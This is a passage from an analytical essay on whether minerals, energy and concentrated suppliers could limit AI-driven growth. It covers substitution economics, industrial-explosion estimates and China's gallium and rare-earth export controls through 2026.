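| Resource supply | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 89 | 69 |
| 1% | 91 | 79 | 17 |
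| 0.1% | 91 | 71 | 2 |

When σ is above 1, output levels off at about 90 even with no resource. Adding capital can then raise output from there, so a finite resource stock slows growth but cannot end it.

When σ is below 1, the formula limits output per unit of resource to γ^(1/ψ), however much capital the economy has. At σ = 0.5, the limit in this example is 20 times the present level. Without technical progress, a stock that would last 50 years at today's rate of use could therefore never support more than 1,000 years' worth of today's output, so output must eventually decline. An economy that grew by 25 per cent a year would reach that total in less than 25 years.

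At exactly σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = K^α L^β R^γ, the Cobb-Douglas function. Production still needs some of the resource, but output per unit of it has no upper limit, so enough capital can compensate for an ever-smaller flow. Solow proved that consumption can then stay constant forever if capital's share α is larger than the resource's share γ, and in practice it is several times as large. But his proof assumes that the population does not grow and machines never wear out. If either assumption fails, consumption per person declines unless technology improves.

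Technical progress changes the picture a great deal. In the Cobb-Douglas case with steady growth, consumption per person grows at the rate

(τ − γn − γu)/(1 − α),

where τ is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and u is the fraction of the remaining stock that the economy uses each year. Take a 5 per cent resource share, a 30 per cent capital share, a constant population and 1 per cent progress a year. Using up 3 per cent of the remaining stock annually cuts growth from 1.4 to 1.2 per cent. On these assumptions, exhaustion costs an economy very little.

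Progress can also sustain an economy with σ below 1 if it raises the efficiency with which the resource is used at least as fast as the supply shrinks. Groth gives the example of American power stations, which needed nearly seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1900 and less than one pound by the 1960s. Even a perfect power station would need about a third of a pound, so efficiency could rise only about threefold more. Other inputs, such as the metal needed for a given amount of computing, may be much further from any physical minimum.

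### Whether σ is above or below 1

Stiglitz proposed a test in his chapter of Smith's volume. If σ were well below 1, resources that became scarcer should have taken a sharply rising share of national income. Over a century they mostly hadn't. Land once took as much as half of income and now takes far less, although there are many more people per acre. Groth points out that a low σ would produce the same record if technology had saved enough of the resource, so the test cannot separate substitution from invention. Studies disagree about how well capital replaces energy. Stiglitz doubted that past data would settle the argument, because the answer depends on the elasticity when the resource is nearly gone, which nobody has observed.

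Akimitsu cites an American government estimate that doubling the price would cut the use of heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 per cent. That implies an elasticity of about 0.8, which is below 1 and so favours the pessimists, though the estimate covers only one kind of magnet and one size of price rise.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who also wrote on thermodynamics, thought the whole exercise was misconceived. He argued that capital is made of metal and energy, so an economy that adds machines to replace a dwindling resource uses more of that resource to build them. The objection is sound if capital means more of the same machines. Groth argues in defence that it has to mean better machines, which do more with less material, and that consumers must also shift towards services. A plan to fill deserts with factories doesn't fit that description, but growth in computing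 fits it fairly well, since each generation of chips does more calculations with a similar weight of silicon.

### Why a tenfold price rise may hardly matter

A chipmaker's exposure to the price of a mineral depends on the mineral's cost share, the fraction of a chip's cost that goes to it. If C is the cost of a chip, p the price of the mineral and x the amount in each chip, the cost share is θ = px/C. Akimitsu uses the standard result that, for a small change in the mineral's price, the percentage rise in the chip's cost equals θ times the percentage rise in that price.

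Suppose that gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a $1,000 chip, or $1. If the price of gallium rose tenfold and the manufacturer used the same amount, the chip would cost $1,009, an increase of 0.9 per cent. Using less gallium would make the increase smaller. For an input that made up 30 per cent of a product's cost, the same price rise would nearly quadruple the cost of the product.

A company that sells scarce AI chips can outbid almost any other user of a minor metal, which is a strong point in the economists' favour. In an open market, a general shortage would affect makers of lamps or paint before it affected computing. Electricity matters more because it is the largest operating cost of running an AI model, but by Akimitsu's count it is still a small part of the total cost once hardware is included.

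The formula applies only while the buyer can still get x, so a small cost share does not protect a manufacturer that cannot buy the material at all. If a $1,000 chip needs a gram of metal worth a dollar and the manufacturer cannot get that gram, it loses the $1,000 sale. Low cost shares also make companies careless before a shortage, because they see little reason to spend millions designing out an input that costs almost nothing.

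### Inputs without a substitute, and by-products

The economists' case is weakest for materials that have no good replacement and whose supply doesn't respond to price. Rare-earth magnets nearly fit this description. The usual alternative, ferrite, has about a tenth of the magnetic strength, and recyclers collect fewer than 5 per cent of old magnets. Substitutes for tungsten only reduce how much of it a product needs. High prices for such materials may lead manufacturers to use a third or a half less, but then bring little more relief until new mines open. Manufacturers would have to repeat that saving every year or two to keep pace with fast growth in computing.

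Higher prices do even less to increase the supply of by-products such as gallium and helium. Once producers are recovering all they can, output barely responds to the by-product's own price. If gallium brings in 1 per cent of an alumina refinery's revenue, for example, doubling its price raises that revenue by just 1 per cent, which is too little to justify processing more bauxite.

Gallium recovery is far from complete, however. Akimitsu cites an estimate that refiners could produce five times the present supply as a by-product of existing bauxite and zinc processing if they fitted the equipment. Western refiners process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. A fivefold increase would cover about seven years of growth at 25 per cent a year, after which supply could rise only as fast as aluminium production or recovery technology allowed.

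Investors also have to believe that the high price will last. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Anyone who builds a recovery plant during a shortage risks being undercut in the same way, so the high prices that Simon and Crawford rely on can still bring little investment.

### When the hardest input to improve sets the pace

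Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the mathematics of low substitution to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They modeled the economy as a large set of necessary tasks that cannot easily replace one another. When machines take over a task, its output becomes cheap and plentiful, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending moves to whatever has improved least. Growth then depends less and less on the tasks that machines do very well, and more on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

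Suppose, for example, that spending is at first split equally between computing and physical materials, and that σ = 0.5. If computing increases 100-fold and materials only double, output rises by a factor of 3.9, and materials then take 98 per cent of spending. Further computing would add little. With materials still only doubled, even an unlimited increase in computing would raise output by no more than a factor of 4.

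Aghion, Jones and Jones were thinking mainly of tasks that people do, but their argument also applies to minerals and power if machines cannot quickly increase the supply of them. In Groth's model, a resource is growth-essential if the sector that generates growth, such as research, cannot work without it. A shortage of such a resource reduces both present output and future inventions, including inventions that would have relieved the shortage. If AI systems do more of the world's research, the materials in their chips become growth-essential.

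The counterargument is that the elasticity of substitution, σ, can change because it depends on the techniques people know. A new technique can make an essential input optional, as kerosene did with whale oil. Substitution can therefore be low in the short run but high over decades. The short-run figure is the relevant one for forecasts of superintelligence within a few years, unless AI itself speeds up the search for alternatives.

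An input's share of a product's cost can show whether it has become the input that most limits growth. As a material starts to hold back growth, its price rises and it makes up a larger share of the product's cost, as materials do in the example. Minerals are still a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so their gradual depletion is not what limits computing today. Cost shares would not warn of a sudden loss of supply, because they could stay negligible until shipments stopped.

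## The view that advanced AI would expand its own resource supply

The economists' case assumes that people do the inventing, prospecting and digging, at a human pace. A newer argument is that if AI systems could do the work of geologists, engineers and miners, they could increase the supply of metals and power, which would go into more chips and robots. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes such a loop for chips, in which robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, the new chips are used to train better AI, and that AI designs better robots.

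Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, extend the loop to the whole physical economy in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call the result an industrial explosion, meaning runaway growth of production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. They present the paper as a rough research note, but much of the later discussion starts from their estimates.

### Three stages and a loop

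In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems use the recordings to advise each worker and to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. These gains multiply to a factor of 12, which they round down to about 10. The increase happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

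In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days, which Davidson and Hadshar take as a hint of how fast the loop could eventually run.

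One estimate of the first doubling time for robots is based on American manufacturers, which own buildings and machines worth about twice the value they add each year. At that ratio, factories that made only more factories would need about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other method, in the appendix to *The Industrial Explosion*, starts from wages. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average labourer, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing fleet would need new factories, which would cost far more than a share of an existing factory, especially if built quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then cut it to about one year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose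 pay is part of a robot's price.

These estimates are rough, with a doubling time of about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Both methods assume that owners reinvest all output. Davidson told a commenter that only about 20 per cent of output is reinvested today, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

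The growth is explosive because robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, and production reaches 4,096 times its starting level after about five and a half years. No physical process can follow that curve to its end, so the question is which limit stops it and when.

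### Growth rates from industrial statistics

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, looked for a firmer basis in government statistics. His series on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He combines these with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out to ask how fast the economy could grow with today's production methods if robots and computers did all the work and all output went into expansion.

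The condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Per unit of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the equipment that has to be replaced each year, and B the stock of equipment needed. The answer is the largest growth rate g at which every industry's output can cover the inputs used up, the replacement equipment and the additional equipment needed for growth. With a single industry, g is (1 − a − d)/b. If each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment and needs 70 cents of equipment in place, g is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57 a year, and output doubles in 1.2 years.

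The table gives Binder's results, converted into doubling times. Each row adds its burden to those above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as now | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New plants take months to build | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
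| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is right, which would let one eight-chip server replace more than 100 workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers different methods, such as doing without offices and using cheap equipment that wears out sooner, and reaches doubling times of four to eight months. Binder expects less from better management than Davidson and Hadshar, who assume a threefold gain from running firms better. The best tenth of plants produce at least 50 per cent more per unit of input than the average plant, but Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, which suggests a gain of under 20 per cent from running plants better.

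The calculation is good evidence that steel, concrete and machine tools do not take decades to reproduce themselves. It is much weaker evidence about the minor metals. The tables have no separate rows for tantalum and gallium, which are grouped into broad categories worth billions of dollars. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so no foreign supplier can cut off its imports. His model therefore could not represent a gallium shortage, even one that stopped every chip plant in the country.

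### Whether chip production would be the slowest part

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be hard. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small fraction of the equipment a growing economy needs, even under pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If chip plants take longer to build than other factories, builders can start more of them earlier.

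The commenter objected that a small share of cost does not show that extra money can quickly expand a very complex industry with long lead times, and suggested that chips might become the obstacle after, say, the fourth doubling. Another participant asked whether the problem was limited to the most advanced chips, since older types are easier to make in quantity. Binder conceded that he had not examined the industry in detail and that one of his larger sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck.

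He also assumed that AI workers need about as much computing as a brain. On his figures, the computing equipment for one worker costs about $3,300. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, the equipment would cost $3.3 million per worker, and chips would dominate the calculation. Binder accepts that this would slow growth considerably but expects falling costs to remove the problem fairly soon. The commenter has the stronger argument on the narrower point, because a calculation based on cost shares cannot show how fast an industry with very few equipment suppliers can grow.

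### What AI has added to supply so far

The industrial explosion requires AI that can do nearly all physical and mental work. Current AI systems can help with parts of mining and materials research, but the results so far are much smaller than the projections.

Most of the money in mineral exploration goes on drilling, and most holes find nothing worth mining. Machine-learning programs combine maps of magnetism, gravity and rock chemistry with old drill results to rank the places to drill next. KoBold Metals, an American company built on this idea, is best known for its Mingomba copper project in Zambia. Earlier companies had found the deposit, but KoBold's drilling helped to show how large and rich it is. The company plans to start producing in the 2030s, so any gain in copper supply is still a projection.

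Ore processing offers quicker but smaller gains. Software can adjust grinding and chemical separation minute by minute as the rock changes. But copper mills typically recover 85 to 90 per cent of the metal already, so even perfect control would yield less than a fifth more. Recovery of by-products such as gallium and germanium could increase far more, but better software does little to reduce the cost of the equipment needed.

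In materials design, AI can propose a substitute before anyone has made it. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. They asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which had a measured stiffness of 169 gigapascals. A chemist later argued that the compound had been known since 1972. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once. New materials take longer to check, and a chipmaker would need years of tests to see whether one withstands heat and electric current over time before putting it into production.

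The use of driverless machines is most advanced in mining. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng deployed 100 driverless electric trucks at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, which supplied much of the technology, says they are 20 per cent more productive than trucks with drivers. Such trucks make digging cheaper, but they don't speed up permitting or the building of shafts and processing plants. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder takes this as a sign of the speed robot crews could match or beat, although Tesla used human crews.

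### Poorer ore and the end of cheap oil

Faster mining uses up the best ore sooner. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, and that more robots would mean more miners. They add that the human body, a capable worker made mostly of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen, shows that useful machines don't need rare metals. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that the historical record is too short to rule out a future cap. The economy has grown by four or five powers of ten in 10,000 years, the reader argued, so hitting a resource limit would be surprising during the next tenfold growth but much less surprising during the next thousandfold. An industrial explosion could bring thousandfold growth within a decade or so.

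Binder's figures for copper put numbers on the disagreement. Mines now work ore with about 0.5 per cent copper, and Binder estimates how far the grade of the poorest ore in use would fall as the economy grew:

| Size of economy | Copper grade of poorest ore | Mining equipment per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

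Mining poorer ores would barely slow overall growth. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the economy's doubling time would rise from 10.6 months to 11.1. But the smooth decline in copper ore grades may end at about 0.1 per cent. Below that, according to work by the geologist Brian Skinner in the 1970s, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out, and its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock. Extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. At one doubling a year, the economy would grow tenfold in under four years, which would bring copper close to this barrier.

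Aluminium can replace copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and bauxite and clay contain enormous amounts of the metal. Substitution is a convincing answer for power lines and motors, which use far more copper than chips do. The worst cases on Binder's list are dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets, and iridium. He expects that at ten times today's output, each tonne of either would need seven times as much mining equipment as it does now.

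Oil is a harder limit. Binder puts the remaining recoverable oil at 1,500 billion barrels, and estimates that doubling the world's buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion. Growing them fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, so a growing robot economy would have to switch to electricity or to other fossil fuels. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, the economy's doubling time would lengthen from 0.9 years to about 1.5. Four hours of storage does not last a night, so an economy with a reliable solar supply would grow more slowly.

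A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's work argued that solar panels take between one and four years to generate the energy used to make them, which limits how fast a solar-powered factory can double. Another replied that no law of physics requires panels to take so long, and that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in a few days. The objection therefore holds for present panels but would be weaker if AI can design much lighter ones.

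### Permits, queues and the first expansion

Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives lead times of two to four years for large transformers and seven to ten years or more for high-voltage lines, partly because of permits and lawsuits. Binder's faster estimates exclude all time spent on regulation, as well as order backlogs, on the grounds that a backlog reflects a shortage of factories rather than the time it takes to make a transformer.

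Delays cost more the faster an economy grows. Suppose that capital would grow at a rate k if every machine worked as soon as someone paid for it, but that each takes τ years to come into service. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = k·e^(−gτ).

With k at 0.8 a year, the doubling time is 0.9 years with no delay, 1.0 with a three-month delay, 1.8 with a two-year delay and 3.5 with a seven-year delay. A robot economy would not have to wait seven years for everything, but waiting for power lines could slow whatever depends on them.

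Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighboring state, and if one country refused them, a rival would gain a much larger industrial base. This is persuasive for factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but less so for mines, which have to be where the ore is, even if people there object. If a metal comes from only a few places, a handful of local refusals could severely limit its supply.

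The most serious difficulty for this view is that the first robots have to come from today's mines, grids and factories, which mostly serve consumers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output and primary metals nearly 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent and 0.6 per cent in the United States now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover and finds that it takes several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and roughly another two to double again. Binder also expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid one another for machinery and materials.

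Those four years begin only when AI can do almost any job. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has taken over mental work. An industrial explosion therefore cannot supply the metals and power for the chips that are supposed to start it, and in its first years it would make competition for resources worse. If AI improved quickly through better software alone, it might need few extra materials to reach that point. Otherwise, reaching superintelligence depends on ordinary mines and power stations, with whatever modest help present AI can give.

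### How far away the physical ceilings are

Proponents accept that growth on Earth must end, and expect the limit to be energy rather than metal. Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of this could run 10¹⁴ robots, or more than 10,000 per person, if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. When they made this calculation, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

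People now use energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth is 500 times as much, and all of it is 10,000 times as much. AI chips draw about 30 gigawatts, which could grow more than 300,000-fold before reaching 5 per cent of sunlight. But with exponential growth, a 500-fold increase in total energy use takes only nine doublings. That would take nine years at one doubling a year, or about 270 years at 2.3 per cent annual growth.

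Waste heat sets a lower ceiling on nuclear and fossil power, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A hundred times today's energy use, which is fewer than seven doublings away, would release about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would add to any warming from emissions. Solar power largely avoids the problem because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb some light that pale ground would have reflected.

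Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate a more extreme limit, at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Reaching it would take about 22,000 times present energy use if the planet radiated heat perfectly into space. The Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. They write that efficiency cannot overcome this limit. That is true of energy use, but computing could keep growing on a fixed supply of energy as long as chips became more efficient.

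Damage to nature could set a limit well below any of these. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's work doubted that rainforests would survive an industrial explosion, because governments have failed to make polluters pay even for carbon. Davidson said in that discussion that he was arguing only that explosive growth is feasible, not that it would be good. Countries could agree to stop early, but each would fear that a rival might not. Some proponents look to space for more material and sunlight. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources there among the challenges that rapid progress could bring.

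## The view that control of a few suppliers matters more than total supply

Plentiful ore doesn't help a buyer whose only supplier has stopped shipping. People who worry about chokepoints therefore ask who can cut off a supply and how long buyers would need to replace it. By this reasoning, a country that controls the supply of a material can gain political power from it, even if the material is cheap and abundant.

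### From trading partners to network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). An essay in *American Affairs* describes one of his main cases, Germany's effort in the 1930s to dominate trade with smaller and weaker states. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. If either government had stopped the trade, Bulgaria would have faced a crisis and Germany would barely have been affected. Germany could therefore win concessions without carrying out any threat.

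Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, in which trade lets a state stockpile what it would need in a conflict and buy from partners it trusts. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour in today's rare-earth stockpiles and efforts to make more chips at home.

Hirschman mostly studied pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the idea to networks, in which a few hubs often have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over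 others.

To use a hub, a state needs both authority over it and institutions that can give the orders. Farrell and Newman's example is the United States, which together with its allies can monitor the messaging system that banks use for international payments and exclude a country from it. The United States can also gather information through the internet, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from it. For minerals, the hub is usually a group of refineries and the institution is an export-licensing office. Licence applications name the final user, so the office also learns who depends on the material.

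Farrell and Newman argued against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought that global networks have many possible hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to shrink as new connections form. China's mineral controls are a good test of this disagreement.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which Hirschman introduced in 1945 and Orris Herfindahl later developed independently. If sᵢ is the share of the market held by supplier i, then

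HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Suppose four suppliers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. Their squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index multiplies this sum by 10,000, giving 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American competition agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

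Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each stage of the AI supply chain. The table also shows what each figure counts, because this varies by row.

| Stage | Largest share | Unit counted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | Companies | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three hold 63% | Companies | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Top three hold 74% | Companies | 2,030 |
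| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | Companies | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Companies | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Companies | about 10,000 |
| Copper mining | Chile, 23% | Countries | 1,206 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | Countries | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | Countries | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.

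Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from the models towards the raw materials, and that competition policy has wrongly focused on the models. Part of that rise comes from using an index that counts companies for models but countries for gallium. When Akimitsu groups the developers of leading models by country, the index for models rises from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced processors, which alone gives a country index of at least 8,464. If countries are counted at every stage, concentration rises less than twofold from models to gallium, rather than more than eightfold.

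The risk that supply will be deliberately cut off is best measured by country, because one government licensing office can stop every exporter in its territory, no matter how much those exporters compete. By this measure, several stages of the chip industry are about as exposed to a cutoff as the minerals are.

### Why refineries matter more than ore

Akimitsu also calculated the index at three points in each mineral's supply chain, to see whether geology or investment had produced the concentration.

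| Mineral | Reserves | Mine output | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises at every step for all four. China has 1.3 per cent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, and it has about a third of graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces very little of either. For most of these minerals, other countries could build refineries. If the shortage were geological, they would have to rely on substitutes, recycling and stockpiles.

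The reserve figures are less reliable than the others. *Rare Earths*, the USGS data sheet by Johnston (2026), gives no reserve figure for Burma, which mined about 22,000 tonnes in 2025. But most of the gaps between the columns are too large for such omissions to explain.

Making a material artificially does not always remove dependence on a few suppliers. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke, but the process uses a lot of electricity, and China accounts for 91 to 94 per cent of synthetic battery graphite, about the same as its share of natural graphite processing.

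The index is a poor measure of a supplier's power because it doesn't include how quickly others could replace that supplier. Gallium and extreme-ultraviolet lithography have almost the same score, even though several countries made gallium until cheaper Chinese metal drove them out, while only ASML has ever sold an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Akimitsu accepts that a high market share may not give a supplier power over prices if competitors can enter easily. The index also omits spare capacity, stocks and the harm a cut-off would do, so it is better for finding possible chokepoints than for ranking them.

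### China's controls from 2010 to 2024

In September 2010 the Japanese coastguard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands in the East China Sea. Japanese traders soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. China, which then mined more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, denied ordering an embargo. Researchers still disagree about how far shipments fell. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011 and then collapsed. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China dropped them the next year.

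In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, the first controls aimed at chip materials. The rules required a committed end user for every shipment, which made it hard for foreign companies to rebuild their stocks. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), the price of gallium inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) puts the price rise outside China at 50 to 100 per cent.

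In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Miners News, citing the Associated Press, describes the ban as a response to American chip sanctions, which had just added 140 companies to a list of firms that American suppliers need a licence to sell to.

Forecasts of the damage differed widely. MiningNews reported in *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole* that the USGS expected a complete ban to reduce American output by $3.4 billion and said gallium prices could rise by more than 150 per cent. FP Analytics estimated a loss of $600 billion from a 30 per cent disruption of gallium, about 176 times as much for a smaller shock. The actual outcome was far closer to the lower estimate. The table uses figures from Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the next edition of the USGS data sheet.

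| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium used, tonnes | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Gallium metal imported, tonnes | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Average import price per kilogram | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Gallium arsenide wafers imported, tonnes | 424 | 163 | 152 | 110 |

American companies used slightly more gallium in the year of China's export ban than in the year before. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that China raised costs but gained no lasting leverage, because the United States bought from Japan, Germany and Canada and made more of its own wafers. Retail prices for high-purity gallium outside China more than tripled between January 2023 and January 2026, and small buyers suffered most from the increase.

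Wafer imports fell sharply, but China had supplied less than 5 per cent of them before the licensing rules, so the loss of Chinese wafers explains little of the drop. If American chipmakers had made far fewer gallium devices, gallium consumption should have fallen too. AI processors are made of silicon, so the rules did not directly affect them.

The United States still depended on Chinese gallium after changing suppliers. Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of new gallium in 2025, two thirds of it in Russia, while the United States alone imported 25 tonnes of the metal. Most of the difference must have come from Chinese metal passing through other countries, from old stocks or from recycled factory scrap. The index is misleading here as well. It is only about 1,850 when calculated from the countries that shipped gallium metal to the United States in 2021–24, compared with 9,804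 for world production. The American success depended on China continuing to supply Japan, Canada and Germany. A ban that covered them too, or that China could enforce against resale, would have been much harder to cope with.

The evidence on germanium is weaker. Retail prices outside China rose about two and a half times in three years. American imports rose from 14 tonnes in 2022 to 22 in 2023, stayed near that level in 2024 and fell to 7 in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane suspect that companies had stockpiled germanium and believe that consumption held up, but the USGS publishes no annual consumption figures to confirm this.

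### Rare-earth controls and the truce

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep strong magnets working when hot. Magnet shipments slowed for weeks, and in May Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets, which account for a tiny fraction of the price of a car. The visible losses were in car production rather than chip production.

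In Johnston's figures, the average price of samarium oxide rose only from $2.01 to $2.82 a kilogram between 2024 and 2025, and that of gadolinium oxide only from $28 to $30. These are prices at the port of shipment, so they are a poor guide to what a company without a licensed supplier would have paid.

In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Makers of the most advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval. Most of these rules had not taken effect when Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea at the end of the month. China then suspended them for a year, along with its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms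 already on it.

This exchange is the best evidence that mineral controls can win concessions. Kumar and Kotasthane's conclusion about gallium doesn't apply to rare earths, because there were fewer other ways to get magnets and factories ran short within weeks.

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China extended each by about two months. On 9 November the Ministry of Commerce extended the pause on the October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause never covered the April 2025 licences, which remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users remains in force,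 according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China has suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States, but exporters still need a licence for each sale, so China can adjust the flow without announcing anything. Chinese customs records show no gallium metal going directly to the United States from June 2023 until late 2026, although the ban had been on hold for a year. The News International's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023 amid truce* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that China cleared one shipment at around the time Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November. The shipment weighed less than a tonne, under three weeks of American use. China also banned helium exports in 2026.

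### The American lever

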